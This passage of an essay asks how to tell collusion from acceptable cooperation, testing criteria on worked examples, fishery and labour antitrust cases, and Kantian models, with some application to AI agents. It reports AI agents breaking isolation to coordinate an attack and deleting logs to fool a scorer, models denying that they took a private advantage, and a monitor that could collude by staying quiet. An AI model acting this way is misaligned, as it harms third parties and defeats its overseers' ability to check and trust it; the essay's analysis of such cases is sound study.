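AI researchers often define collusion as unwanted cooperation without specifying whose wishes count. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for "unwanted cooperation between AI systems", and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies it to agents that cooperate "in an undesired manner". The two sellers in the earlier example want their restraint, but their customers don't. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, concludes that there is no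 neutral definition because wanted and unwanted cooperation have much the same structure.

The fishers and the sellers have identical payoffs, but people who object to a cartel can usually give a reason, and that reason can be tested on other cases. This section tests six such reasons on the same five cases: fishers who sell at a fixed price, network senders, two sellers, a bidding ring, and workers who bargain jointly. In the first three cases, each participant cuts back from 4 to 3 and earns 18 instead of 16. The bidding ring and the workers require separate numbers.

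### A bidding ring and a joint wage demand

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, or the reserve price if that is higher. Bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

Suppose Ann and Ben send delegates to such an auction. The painting for sale is worth 10 to Ann, 8 to Ben and nothing to its owner, who has set a reserve of 2. If the delegates compete, Ann wins and pays 8. If they form a ring, Ben's delegate stays away, and Ann wins and pays 2. She can then share her gain with Ben, for example by paying him 3.

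| | Delegates compete | Delegates form a ring |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 8 | 2 |
| Ann's gain | 2 | 5 (8, minus 3 for Ben) |
| Ben's gain | 0 | 3 |
| Owner's revenue | 8 | 2 |
| Total surplus | 10 | 10 |

The owner loses 6 and the bidders gain 6. Total surplus stays the same because Ann gets the painting either way.

The workers live in a town with one employer. Each worker makes goods that sell for 12 on the world market. Some workers will accept a lower wage than others, so a wage of 6 attracts 6 workers, a wage of 7 attracts 7, and so on. If the workers negotiate separately, the employer does best by paying 6. It then hires 6 workers and makes 6 on each, a profit of 36. (A wage of 5 or 7 would bring in 35.)

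If the workers' delegates jointly insist on a wage of 9, nine workers want the job, and the employer hires them all because it still makes 3 on each. Its profit falls to 27. The workers' surplus, which is their pay minus the lowest pay they would have accepted, rises from 18 to 40.5. Total surplus rises from 54 to 67.5 because the employer had been hiring fewer people to keep wages down.

### Secrecy

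Many people think of collusion as secret. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it as secret coordination among agents that departs from the system designer's rules and benefits the agents at the expense of others. Hammond and colleagues say the word usually implies secrecy, but they don't include secrecy in their own definition. One commenter on the LessWrong essay thinks secrecy is the only difference between cooperation and collusion. On this view, agents that work together on a coding task are cooperating if they would happily tell an outsider what they are doing, and colluding if they want to hide it.

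Secrecy as a criterion fits the citric acid producers, who met in secret, and the farmers of Valencia, whose water court sits in public. It doesn't fit OPEC, which announces its production targets. If Ann and Ben told the owner about their ring, the owner would still lose 6. The fishers might keep their pact secret so that nobody else learns how good the fishing has become, and fish buyers would lose nothing as a result.

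The essay gives a counterexample. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an improvised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from humans, yet people readily described them as colluding. A commenter objects that the agents tried to delete logs of their actions. The author replies that the agents did so to fool an automated scorer.

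Secrecy could still be useful as evidence, since people tend to hide what others would object to. Zeng and Rudzicz ran a small test of whether AI agents do the same. In a bluffing card game, they used neutral wording to offer four recent models a private advantage. They then asked the models that accepted it whether they had. In some runs, they also told the models that the observer could see only their answer.

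In those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 sometimes denied accepting the private advantage but never denied accepting help that was open to every player. Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the private advantage and usually denied accepting the fair help too. Claude Opus 5 accepted both and admitted it every time. Concealment was therefore some evidence of wrongdoing in the OpenAI models, but an investigator who relied on it would also have suspected Sonnet 5 in most cases of fair help and missed Opus 5 accepting the private advantage. The test included few cases of fair help, so the contrast is only suggestive.

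### Threats

Tran and Yu treat the threat of punishment as the mark of collusion. This is a sensible way to find out whether high prices will last, but it misclassifies both good and bad restraint. It would count Valencia's irrigation system as collusion because the farmers fine anyone who takes water out of turn. It would not count two Kantian sellers who hold back whatever happens, even though they keep the price at 6.

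The ring shows how arbitrary the results can be. Once Ann has paid Ben, he gains nothing by bidding anyway, because her bid of 10 still beats his 8. To win, he would have to bid more than 10 and pay 10 for a painting that is worth 8 to him. So the ring needs no punishment to keep him from bidding. Ben's delegate might say that it will bid unless Ann pays, but bidding is what a competitor would do.

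If the winner paid their own bid instead, Ann would bid 2, and Ben could gain 5 by breaking the agreement and bidding 3, so the ring would need some way to punish him. Whether the owner was the victim of collusion would depend on the auction's format.

### Total surplus or consumer surplus?

An economist might judge the restraint by its results rather than by how it works. Under a total welfare standard, an arrangement is harmful if it reduces total surplus. Under a consumer welfare standard, it is harmful if it makes customers worse off. The two sellers' arrangement fails both tests, since total surplus falls by 10 and customers lose 14.

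The standards can give different results when cooperation also saves costs. Suppose each seller pays 12 for a warehouse, and the two agree to share one and to restrict their sales. Total surplus, net of warehouse costs, rises from 40 to 42, but customers lose 14, so the agreement passes the total welfare standard but fails the consumer standard. Sharing the warehouse without restricting sales would do better on both standards, raising total surplus to 52 with no loss to customers.

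The argument for counting total surplus is that profits also go to people. A cartel's shareholders may be pensioners and its customers may be rich, so a transfer from customers to owners isn't obviously a loss to society. The argument against is that customers never agreed to the transfer, and nothing obliges the sellers to give any of it back.

Whether the bidding ring is wrong depends on how this disagreement is resolved. Total surplus is 10 with or without the ring, so the ring is acceptable under a total welfare standard even though it takes three quarters of the owner's revenue. The ring may still reduce total welfare later if the owner suspects it and raises the next reserve to 9. If the highest bidder at that auction values the painting at 7, it will go unsold and everyone will lose. But by this argument, the ring is wrong only if the owner at least suspects it.

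A consumer welfare standard doesn't work well here either, at least if taken literally, because the ring's victim is a seller. If Ann and Ben are dealers who pass on some of their savings, their customers may even benefit. In both the two-seller case and the ring, the arrangement harms somebody outside it, whether a buyer or a seller.

Research on AI agents sometimes uses a measure close to total surplus. *Colosseum* (2026) studies systems in which all the agents are supposed to pursue one joint goal but some have hidden objectives. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Colosseum* measures collusion by regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best one available. This measure suits a team of coding agents with one employer better than it suits delegates, because delegates' principals want different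 things and care how the total is divided.

### Harm to people outside the arrangement

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, put harm to others at the centre of a formal definition. Rose and colleagues set it out as follows. Take a game with a group of at least two colluders, C, and a separate group of at least one victim, V. Let π and π′ be two joint policies, meaning two complete descriptions of how all the players behave, and let U be a player's payoff. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

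U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j in C, and

U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i in V.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria. Foxabbott and colleagues leave out secrecy and intention because victims suffer the same harm with or without them.

Zeng and Rudzicz apply this definition to their card game, using play without the secret tools as the baseline. Partners who could send each other private messages scored 31.8 points per game on average, up from 10.3, while the other players did worse. In most of their messages, the partners promised not to challenge each other's bluffs.

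Among the five cases, the definition separates the fishers and senders, who have no victims, from the sellers and the ring. But it has to include the victims as players, because a model of the market that contains only the two sellers will show no collusion, no matter how high the price is.

The strong version leaves out some harmful cases. It excludes two sellers who hold back unconditionally, because each would earn more by cheating. Their customers lose 14, the same amount as when two sellers restrain each other with a grim trigger, which the strong version does cover because neither seller can gain by changing course alone.

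Rose and colleagues object to the definition for a different reason, which is that applying it requires knowing each agent's payoff. Language models may not have consistent preferences, and it is hard to say what the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained. They instead let an outside party, such as a platform operator, decide which actions are harmful. They also require communication, but agents that watch one another's past actions count as communicating, so sellers who collude tacitly can still qualify.

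This is practical for someone building a detector, but it relies heavily on the operator to label harm. Suppose the two sellers trade on an online marketplace that takes 10% of their revenue. The marketplace earns 3.2 when they compete and 3.6 when they hold back, so it has little reason to label their restraint as harmful.

### Ordinary competition harms people too

Two friends pool their savings to open a shop that neither could afford alone. It competes with two existing sellers. With three sellers, each sells 3 units at a price of 3 and earns 9, so the existing sellers' earnings fall from 16 each to 9. The existing sellers lose 14 in total, the same amount that customers lose when the original two sellers form a cartel.

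Under the formal definition, the friends have colluded, because both of them gain and both existing sellers lose. Their shop also meets the strong version, since not investing is also a Nash equilibrium, in which neither friend can gain by investing alone. But hardly anyone would call opening a shop collusion, and customers gain 8.5 from it.

The LessWrong essay makes a similar objection using the example of an AI system that tries to break into a data centre. A second AI system notices and alerts the human staff, who shut the first one down. The second system and the staff have cooperated at the first system's expense, so the first system could claim to be the victim of collusion.

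A commenter on the essay replies that a loss counts only if it is a kind of harm that society disallows. Two friends may work on a business plan that will hurt their competitors, because competitors have no right to be free from competition. Outsiders' losses should therefore be measured against what they are entitled to, not simply against what they would otherwise have had. Shops aren't entitled to keep their customers, and an AI system isn't entitled to hack a data centre. On this view, customers are entitled to sellers who set their prices separately.

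This fixes the harm criterion, but it now depends on a separate judgment about what people are entitled to. In the workers' case, that judgment determines whether their joint demand harms the employer. If the employer is entitled to have workers negotiate one by one, the demand costs it 9. If it is entitled only to the profit it would make when competing with other employers, it loses nothing, because competition would raise the wage to 12 and leave no profit.

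Even when people agree about rights, the benchmark can be hard to work out. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) points out that in financial markets the efficient price moves with the asset's underlying value. To detect collusion there, researchers have to look for prices that keep departing from that value, instead of comparing prices with a fixed level as they do in the pricing experiments.

### Could the people affected reasonably accept it?

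One way to settle what people are entitled to is to ask what they could reasonably be expected to accept. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a theory of this kind, in which an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to others by principles they could not reasonably reject. The theory doesn't require actual consent. A monopolist may refuse to accept a competitor, but the refusal isn't reasonable if it would leave everyone else worse off.

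Fish buyers have no reason to reject a pact that leaves them no worse off, and the people whose low-priority traffic uses the spare capacity have a reason to welcome one. The two sellers would find their pact much harder to justify to their customers, who would lose 14 so that the sellers could gain 4. The sellers' gain is also too small to compensate the customers for their loss.

The ring is less clear than it first seems, because the owner can object to losing 6, but the bidders would lose 6 if rings were banned. Some philosophers and economists ask what rule people would choose if they didn't know which side they would be on. Someone with an equal chance of being on either side might reject the cartel, because its victims lose more than its members gain. But the ring's gains and losses are equal, so this version of the test has the same difficulty as total surplus.

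The owner's better argument is that Ann and Ben took advantage of an auction meant to make bidders compete while quietly removing the competition. This objection is based on the auction's purpose and depends little on the size of the loss.

The workers can probably justify their demand. They gain 22.5 and the employer loses 9, but the employer still makes a profit of 27 and knows what they are doing. It also has a say in the wage, though not in whether the workers combine. The employer could reply that the workers might use the same power to demand 11.50 next year, or that it took the risk of opening a factory in the town. The criterion's main weakness is that reasonable people disagree about how much weight such objections deserve. People can use it to identify what to argue about, but a delegate applying it would have to judge which objections are reasonable.

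### What is the competition for?

The philosopher Joseph Heath looks for the answer in the purpose of markets. His book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) argues that the duties of business are already implicit in the norms of market competition. According to *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019), Heath defends competitive markets because they tend towards Pareto efficiency, which he considers the "implicit morality of the market". In his view, firms may seek profit, but they shouldn't create or exploit market failures, the situations in which markets stop producing efficient results. For example, a seller who hides a defect from buyers profits from a market failure, as does a factory that pollutes for free.

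This explains why opening a shop differs from forming a cartel. According to a review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Heath thinks business ethicists are too quick to treat competition as immoral because it is adversarial. The review compares a healthy market to a good football game, in which the players are also adversaries and the harm they do one another by playing well is part of the point.

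Football also shows what happens when the adversaries stop trying. At the 1982 World Cup, a West German win over Austria by one or two goals would send both teams through and eliminate Algeria. West Germany scored after ten minutes, and for much of the rest of the match neither side seriously tried to score. They played in front of a full stadium, nobody proved an agreement, and the result stood. The teams still cheated Algeria and the spectators out of the contest that the match was supposed to be.

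The criterion is whether a joint restraint defeats a competition that society has set up for the benefit of others. The cartel's restraint does, because customers are supposed to benefit when sellers compete. The bidding ring's does too, because an auction uses competition to get the owner a good price. The race for fish doesn't benefit buyers when the price is fixed, and overfishing is itself a market failure, so on Heath's view the fishers' restraint corrects a failure instead of creating one. The same applies to senders whose restraint relieves congestion.

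Some AI researchers reason similarly, though without Heath's theory. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) don't define collusion formally, but they note that people sometimes don't want AI agents to cooperate. Their example is that firms should generally compete on price. Like Hammond and colleagues, they also mention safety methods that rely on AI systems not cooperating, such as having one system check another. A developer who does this has also set up a contest for somebody else's benefit. A monitor whose job is to report the hacker is colluding if it keeps quiet for the hacker's sake.

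But Heath's appeal to efficiency supports only part of this criterion. The ring's outcome is Pareto efficient, since Ann gets the painting and nobody could gain without someone else losing. Heath might answer that rings in general make auctions work less well, even if this one doesn't. If that answer fails, the ring must be wrong because of what it does to the owner, which efficiency doesn't measure. Endörfer and Larue (2022) raise a broader version of this problem in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, arguing that Heath's approach doesn't rule out significant harms even under perfect competition.

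Real markets also depart from the ideal in several ways at once. *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* (Steinberg, 2017) criticizes Heath's theory on this ground. The workers' joint demand, for example, restricts competition but raises total surplus by 13.5 because the employer already has no competitors. Economists call this a problem of the second best, in which perfecting one part of a market can make things worse when another part falls short of the ideal. Many countries let workers bargain jointly, which suggests that their lawmakers don't want workers to compete with one another in this way. An economist who thinks that employers in a given town do compete for workers may reasonably disagree.

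The hardest question is who decides what a competition is for. The LessWrong essay gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic agreeing to slow down the training of new models. According to the essay, this has the same structure as an agreement among technology firms to spend less on research, which would deprive customers of better and cheaper products. Supporters would say that the slowdown protects everyone from dangerous AI. To decide whether it is collusion or acceptable cooperation, people have to judge how dangerous AI is, which a definition of collusion cannot settle.

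Even so, the competition's purpose is the criterion that gives the most plausible results for the five cases, and harm to excluded parties is usually the best evidence that a restraint has defeated that purpose. It helps least where institutions are new. A market in which delegates trade computing power may have no settled purpose yet, so its designers would have to state one. In the table, "yes" means the arrangement counts as collusion under that row's criterion. Losses are relative to separate play, and the ring is the one in the second-price auction.

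| It is collusion if … | Fishers | Senders | Two sellers | Bidding ring | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the participants keep it secret | Only if they hide it | Only if they hide it | Only if they hide it | Only if they hide it | No, the employer knows |
| they enforce it with threats | Only if they punish overuse | Only if they punish overuse | Only if they punish cheating | No | Only if they punish members who accept less |
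| total surplus falls | No | No | Yes, by 10 | No, unchanged | No, rises by 13.5 |
| an excluded party loses | No | No | Yes, customers lose 14 | Yes, the owner loses 6 | Yes, the employer loses 9 |
| those affected could not reasonably accept it | No | No | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| it defeats a competition set up for others | No | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

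## Can one agreement be both conservation and cartel?

The fishers in the earlier example sold at a world price, so their restraint cost buyers nothing. But many fisheries sell mostly to nearby buyers. When boats in these fisheries catch less, the stock recovers and the price changes too, so one agreement can both conserve fish and act as a cartel.

### A fishery with local customers

Suppose a lake can hold up to 100 tons of fish, and S is the stock it holds now, in tons. Each year the stock grows by S(1 − S/100) tons. If the boats catch exactly that much, the stock stays the same, so the formula gives the sustainable catch for each stock. A small stock yields little because few fish are left to breed, and a nearly full lake yields little because the fish run short of food and space. The yield is greatest, at 25 tons a year, when the stock is 50 tons.

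When the boats land H tons, local buyers pay 40 − H per ton, and consumer surplus is H²/2. For simplicity, the example assumes that catching fish costs nothing.

| | Overfishing | Largest sustainable catch | Cooperative that maximises revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 20 | 50 | about 72 |
| Catch per year | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Price | 24 | 15 | 20 |
| Fishers' revenue | 384 | 375 | 400 |
| Consumer surplus | 128 | 312.5 | 200 |
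| Total surplus | 512 | 687.5 | 600 |

(A stock of about 28 would also sustain a catch of 20. The table assumes the larger stock because, in practice, fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them.)

Under the harm criterion, whether the cooperative harms its customers depends on the benchmark. They are 72 better off than under overfishing but 112.5 worse off than with the largest sustainable catch. The worse the benchmark, the more the cooperative can restrict its catch and raise its price without counting as harmful. If the boats would otherwise empty the lake, buyers would be better off even with a cooperative that landed 5 tons a year and charged 35.

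Even so, restraint conserves fish for buyers only until the stock reaches 50. Up to that point, leaving more fish in the lake raises the catch it can sustain, and the price falls. Beyond 50, more restraint lowers the catch and raises the price. With realistic costs, the dividing line would be somewhat above 50, since a larger stock also saves fuel and time.

The fishers have little reason to stop at the largest sustainable catch, where they earn 375, less than the 384 they earn by overfishing. In this example, restraint earns them more than overfishing only because of the higher price.

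Buyers also have to wait for the benefit. Suppose the boats cut their catch from 16 tons to 10 while the stock recovers. The price rises to 30, and consumer surplus falls from 128 to 50. After three years the stock is about 48, so the boats can land 23 tons in the fourth year and 25 from the fifth. By the end of the fifth year, buyers have gained more than they lost. But a judge who looked at the agreement in its second year would see a smaller catch and a higher price, whether the fishers planned to let the stock grow to 50 or to 72.

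### Fishing cooperatives in court

The Fishermen's Collective Marketing Act (U.S. Code, 1934) partially exempts American fishers from antitrust law, letting them act together in catching, processing and marketing fish. Their association must work for its members' mutual benefit and may not handle more fish from outsiders than from members. It must also either limit members to one vote each or cap dividends at 8%. The Secretary of Commerce can order an association to stop restraining trade if the restraint has "unduly enhanced" the price of fish.

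The Act doesn't mention conservation. According to *Cooperatives in US fisheries* (Kitts and Edwards, 2003), Congress modelled it on a 1922 law that helped small farmers compete with large agribusinesses. Members of a fishing cooperative may agree on the lowest price they will accept, which would be illegal in most industries.

Frank Manaka's case shows one limit of the exemption. In 1940 he agreed to catch sardines for a cannery in Monterey, California. A cooperative of local boat owners had contracts that required the canneries to buy only from it, and it decided which boats supplied which cannery. It didn't assign his boat to any of them. Manaka sold one load there and then left for another port.

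He sued and won in the Northern District of California. In *Manaka v. Monterey Sardine Industries* (1941), Judge James Alger Fee wrote that the owners could not escape antitrust law by claiming to conserve fish when no legislation or proper authority had approved their methods. Their stated aims were to keep the fishing for local boats, guarantee each owner a profit and maintain the price. Two weeks earlier, the cooperative had accepted a court order against monopolistic marketing in the government's case, *United States of America v. Monterey Sardine Industries, Inc* (1941).

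An association of shrimp and oyster fishers in Mississippi went further by fining members who sold below its prices and forbidding dealers to buy from non-members. Members also picketed the docks and used force to stop boats from other states selling their catch. The Fifth Circuit upheld criminal convictions in *Gulf Coast Shrimpers and Oystermans Association v. United States* (1956). It held that the association had exceeded any exemption by trying to shut out everyone who didn't trade at its prices, instead of only fixing what its own members charged.

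The legal scholar Jonathan Adler thinks such rulings may have done more harm than good. Adler (2004) argues in *Conservation Through Collusion* that antitrust law may have stopped fishers from developing better ways to govern themselves. In a shorter version, *Conservation Cartels*, he notes that California's sardine catch fell from over 500,000 tons a year in the 1930s to under 20,000 by the early 1950s. He doesn't claim that the litigation caused the collapse, which changing ocean conditions may have made inevitable.

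The Mississippi association gives him better evidence. The economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found that its minimum prices were usually above the market price for small shrimp but not for large ones. Dealers had less reason to buy small shrimp, so boats waited until later in the season, when the shrimp had grown. The price floor therefore worked much like a minimum size limit, and years later the government introduced rules with the same aim.

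Adler admits that most of these associations cared more about income than conservation, but he argues that the motive doesn't change the effect on the fish stock. In the lake example, the cooperative leaves more fish than the largest sustainable catch would. But the motive matters to buyers because it determines how far the cooperative limits its catch.

The disagreement over benchmarks also appeared in court. In a 1939 case against a fishermen's union on the Pacific coast, the judge asked where the public would get its salmon in a year when the members chose not to fish. Adler replies that the judge should also have asked where the salmon would come from after unlimited fishing. He wants courts to judge such agreements under the rule of reason.

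Kitts and Edwards, who worked for the US fisheries agency, read the cases differently. In their view, the courts objected to coercing outsiders, not to cooperation as such. They also found that several academic authors, including Yandle (1998), had wrongly attributed some of Judge Fee's words to the 1934 Act itself, which made the exemption look much weaker than it was.

The Manaka and Mississippi rulings support Kitts and Edwards on the law, since both accept that fishers may form marketing associations. But Adler identifies a practical problem. If fishers may cooperate but not exclude newcomers, the newcomers can wipe out the gain from restraint, as the third player did in the earlier example. Exclusive contracts kept outsiders away in Monterey, and a few canneries are easier to monitor than many boats at sea. If fishers may not use such methods, someone else has to control who fishes.

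### When a regulator limits the catch

The US government limits the yearly catch of Pacific whiting, a fish used mainly for surimi, the paste in imitation crab meat. From 1997 to 2001, it reserved 34% of the allowed catch for ships that both catch and process whiting. Four companies owned or ran all the licensed ships of this kind. They had an incentive to race for their shared quota, because any fish one company left, another would take.

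In April 1997 the companies asked the Justice Department whether it would object if they divided the quota among themselves. Mundt MacGregor's *Whiting Conservation Cooperative Request For Business Review Letter* (1997) estimated that ending the race would increase productivity by 18% to 24%, a figure supplied by the industry. Slower fishing would also let crews avoid salmon and rockfish, some of which were dangerously scarce. The cooperative's rules banned joint processing, marketing and sales.

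The department approved the plan four weeks later. It said in its announcement, *Justice Department Approves Fish Catchers/Processors Proposal to Allocate Amongst Themselves the Amount* (1997), that ending the race was unlikely to reduce competition in a "regulated output setting" and might even help buyers if the companies got more surimi from the same fish. The approval came in a business review letter, which tells a firm whether the department intends to sue but doesn't exempt the firm from the law.

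A limit of 25 tons on the lake makes the same difference. If four boats divide the limit equally, each may land 6.25 tons, and the price is 15 whether they race or not. If the regulator enforces the limit, it also sets the benchmark, because the boats would land 25 tons without any agreement. A cooperative that lands only 20 tons then costs buyers 112.5 and can no longer cite overfishing as a defense.

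Fishers can still land less than the limit. The four boats would earn 400 together by landing 20 tons, compared with 375 for the full 25. But none of them would cut back alone, because if the other three land their full shares, the fourth earns most by landing all of its own. The danger is that they agree to leave fish in the water, which is one reason the ban on joint sales matters.

According to Kitts and Edwards, the whiting companies had agreed to take their full quota. When the department considered a similar plan for pollock, it noted that the ships had always caught the whole quota and still had enough capacity to do so. Whiting companies also had little to gain from catching less, since whiting supplied only about 4% of the world's surimi. They were in a similar position to the fishers who sold at a world price.

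Buyers abroad had less protection than American buyers. Three of the four companies belonged to a group that the government allowed to agree on surimi prices and quantities in certain export markets. According to Mundt MacGregor's request, American companies made about 39,000 tons of surimi from whiting in a year, and about 34,000 tons of it went to Asia. Counting only American consumers would therefore leave out most of the buyers.

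Salmon fishers in Chignik, Alaska, cooperated even more closely. In 2002, 77 of the 101 permit holders formed an alliance, and the state gave it nearly 70% of the permitted catch. The alliance sent out only 19 boats, shared the profits and negotiated prices with processors. Kitts and Edwards consider the arrangement consistent with the 1934 Act. The members did much of what a cartel does, but the state controlled the total catch, and farmed salmon from around the world competed with theirs.

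The regulator may still choose the wrong limit. Adler points out that fishers with no lasting stake in the stock tend to lobby for higher catches. If the limit on the lake were 16 tons at a stock of 20, dividing it among the boats would end their race but would not help the stock recover.

### Washing machines, coal plants and chickens

Manufacturers can make a similar argument for agreements that reduce pollution or waste. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop selling models that used too much energy. Schinkel and Spiegel (2015), in *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?*, summarise the Commission's reasoning. Buyers would save electricity and water, the environmental benefits outweighed the possible harm to competition, and the manufacturers would still compete on price, washing performance and brand.

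In that case, any harm and much of the benefit fell on the same people, as Article 101(3) requires by reserving a fair share of the benefit for consumers. The overlap was less clear in two later Dutch cases. In one, energy companies agreed to close five coal plants, about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The Dutch competition authority objected that electricity prices would rise while other companies could buy the plants' emission permits and pollute instead. In its view, Dutch consumers would gain too little to make up for the higher prices, even if the world as a whole benefited.

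In the other case, supermarkets planned to replace all ordinary chicken meat with meat from birds kept in better conditions. The authority welcomed the aim but considered the restriction unnecessary. It found that shoppers would pay somewhat more for better treatment, but not enough for them to benefit overall. This method counts a chicken's suffering only to the extent that shoppers will pay to reduce it, so the agreement could fail the test even if the chickens gained a great deal.

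Schinkel and Spiegel ask whether collusion would actually make products more sustainable. In their model, two firms first invest in sustainability and then choose how much to produce. If v is a firm's sustainability level and q its output, firm 1 can charge

p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂,

where a is the basic strength of demand and γ, between 0 and 1, is higher when the two products are more alike. Buyers will pay more for a more sustainable product, and each further improvement costs the firm more than the last.

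If the firms agree to restrict output but invest separately, they invest more than competitors would, because higher profit margins make it more valuable to attract buyers with a better product. Consumers may gain if the products are close substitutes and investment is fairly cheap, but they lose under a broad range of other conditions.

Agreeing on sustainability itself has the opposite effect. When one firm improves its product, it takes customers from the other, so firms that decide together have less reason to invest. Schinkel and Spiegel find that such agreements produce the least investment and leave consumers worse off than competition would. The washing machine makers also agreed on sustainability, but they only ruled out the worst models and could still compete to make better ones. The model has no case with a minimum standard of this kind.

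Authorities might exempt a cartel only if it leaves consumers no worse off than competition would. In the model, this requirement defeats the purpose of the exemption, because the firms then invest less than competitors would. On the lake, a worthwhile agreement could still meet the requirement when the alternative is overfishing. The cooperative's restraint eventually increases the catch, so buyers and fishers can both gain.

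A related question is whether AI developers may coordinate on safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said in September 2026 that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The whiting case suggests treating an agreement to share safety tests differently from an agreement to delay new models. Developers that share tests can still decide separately what to release, whereas a joint delay restricts supply. A joint delay would be easier to defend if a government had set the limit.

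### Why could a union do what fishers could not?

Labour law makes a broader exception. Workers who form a union agree not to undercut one another, and American antitrust law generally allows this. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1941 that the Sherman Act did not apply to union carpenters who refused to work for a brewer, picketed its premises and urged a boycott of its beer. Labour legislation protected the carpenters without requiring them to show that the brewer's customers were unharmed.

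Fishers who sold their own catch could not use the same labour-law exemption. In *Columbia River Packers Association, Inc. v. Hinton* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a dispute over the terms on which fishers sell to a processor is not a labour dispute, because the fishers were not employees and wanted to remain "independent businessmen".

Boat crews could be denied both the labour exemption and the fishing exemption. Kitts and Edwards report that courts repeatedly denied fishers' organisations the protection of labour law, partly because crews received a share of the catch instead of a wage. In 1950, however, a Massachusetts court held that a union of crew members could not use the fishing exemption either. The court regarded the crew members as employees of the boat owners, with no fish of their own to sell.

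The distinction depends on the legal status of the people who cooperate, even when the effects are the same. In the town with one employer, workers jointly demand a wage of 9. If they became self-employed, made the same goods at home and sold them to the firm for at least 9 each, the firm's loss and the rise in total surplus would stay the same, but the workers would probably lose the labour exemption. A delegate that bargains for couriers or drivers would need to check whether the law treats them as employees or as self-employed.

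## Can a universalization rule count people who take no part?

Courts can look up whether a courier is an employee. A delegate deciding mid-negotiation may have no such category, so its developer might prefer to give it a general rule. Roemer's universalization rule is an obvious candidate, but it leads two sellers to supply 3 units each, which raises their customers' price from 4 to 6. The natural fix is to count customers among "all of us", but it isn't obvious how, because customers don't decide how much the sellers supply.

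In 1975 the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont asked why people in some countries don't leave their beer cans on the beach. His answer, as reported in *A brave new world?* (Grafton, Kompas and Long, 2017), was that these people follow Kant's rule and consider what would happen if everyone did the same. This works on a beach because anyone there could drop a can, and they would all have to sit among the cans. The customers of two sellers are in a different position because they don't sell anything, so the rule "Everyone sells 3 units" gives them no action to take.

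Suppose we extend Roemer's definition to include the buyers and ask which common output x they would like the sellers to choose. The sellers still prefer x = 3, but the buyers prefer x = 6, because consumer surplus, (2x)²/2 = 2x², grows until the price reaches zero at that output. A simple Kantian equilibrium has to be every player's favourite, so none exists here. Roemer notes that this is typical when the players' positions differ.

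### Kantian firms

Economists have studied markets in which some firms are Kantian and others are ordinary Nash players. Long (2016), in *Kant-Nash Equilibria in a Quantity-Setting Oligopoly*, introduced an "exclusive" and an "inclusive" equilibrium for such markets. The names seem to refer to which firms a Kantian imagines making the same change when it considers changing its own output. Grafton and colleagues, who include Long, call these firms its co-movers, and explain that his chapter discussed whether they are only the other Kantians or the Nash players too. In both cases the co-movers are sellers, so "inclusive" does not seem to mean that customers are included.

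The choice of co-movers greatly affects customers. Suppose three sellers face the usual demand and two of them are Kantian. In the last row of the table, each Kantian asks whether it would like all three to scale their output by the same factor. This is another version of Roemer's rule.

| | Each Kantian sells | The Nash seller sells | Price | Profits (Kantian, Nash) | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
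| No Kantians (all three Nash) | – | 3 | 3 | –, 9 | 40.5 |
| Kantians imagine only each other moving | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8, 16 | 32 |
| Kantians imagine the Nash seller moving too | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0, 36 | 18 |

In the middle row, the two Kantians behave like one merged firm. The Nash seller benefits most, and the Kantians do slightly worse than if they had competed. In the last row, the more inclusive Kantians want everyone to cut back as long as the total is above 6. But the Nash seller makes up half of whatever they cut, so the total stays above 6 until they sell nothing and customers pay a monopolist's price.

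*Moral Geometry* (2026) studies pairs of one Nash and one Kantian player, and gives an example in which they set prices. In that example, two Nash sellers would each charge 6.67. If one becomes a Kantian that imagines both prices scaling together, it charges about 8.57 and its rival about 7.14. In the climate game that Grafton and colleagues analyse, by contrast, a larger share of Kantian countries improves the environment and makes both types of country better off. Every country in that game both emits and suffers from the emissions, so nobody is in the position of a customer.

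Donduran and Ünveren (2021), in *A Kantian Analysis of Pricing and R & D*, model firms that invest in research before setting prices. If two firms both obtain the better technology, they earn nothing from it when they compete on price but split the monopoly profit when they price as Kantians. Of the arrangements compared, only Kantian pricing combined with competitive research can produce more research than is best for society; all the others produce too little. The measure of what is best for society includes customers' interests, but the firms never consider them.

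The same ambiguity appears in recent work on AI agents. Samoylenko's *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* asks whether language-model agents that share computing resources come close to Kantian behaviour. A Kantian agent considers what would happen if "relevant others" followed the same rule, and these others are relevant because they also use those resources.

A universalization rule depends on two groups: the parties imagined acting alike, and the parties whose gains and losses count. Roemer's rule uses the same group for both. Adding co-movers enlarges the first group, but a rule that includes customers in the sense that matters to them has to enlarge the second. There are at least four ways to try to do this.

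### Everyone buys something

Customers don't set prices in the markets where they shop, but most of them help sell something elsewhere. Esposito and Pessina, in *How the Consumer Welfare Standard Solves the Monopoly Prisoner's Dilemma*, use this to explain why self-interested people might want competition law. Each person would like to act as a monopolist while everyone else competes.

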